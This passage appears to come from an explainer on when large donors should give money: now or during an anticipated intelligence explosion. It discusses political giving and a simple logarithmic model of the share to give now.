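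Carol N's largest example of something to fund now was politics. People would spend about $20 billion on the 2026 American elections, and wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. Kaufman had also begun to favour political donations. But American charities may not pay for election campaigns, so money already in a foundation can't be used this way. The $20 billion is also only what other people spend, which is little evidence of what an extra dollar would achieve. Carol N's other suggestions, which included buying a college and giving $100 million to Manifund's own grant programme, were at least partly a joke.

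A simple model shows how sensitive the choice between 5% and 50% is. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, other donors give $1 billion now, and others hold $10 billion that they will give during the intelligence explosion. All the investments grow at the same rate and returns are logarithmic. Let *w* be how many times as much good a 1% increase in total work does during the explosion as it does now. The best share *x* to give now satisfies

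*w* = (11 − *x*) ÷ (1 + *x*)

The donor should give everything now if *w* is 5 or below, 50% if it is 7, 30% if it is about 8.2, 5% if it is about 10.4, and nothing if it is 11 or above. Nobody can estimate *w* closely enough to tell 7 from 10, so neither side has much basis for a precise percentage.

Small donors face a simpler choice, because diminishing returns hardly affect them. Kaufman gives about $143,000 a year, so he can put all of it into the best projects that larger donors have missed. MacAskill and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for donors like him.
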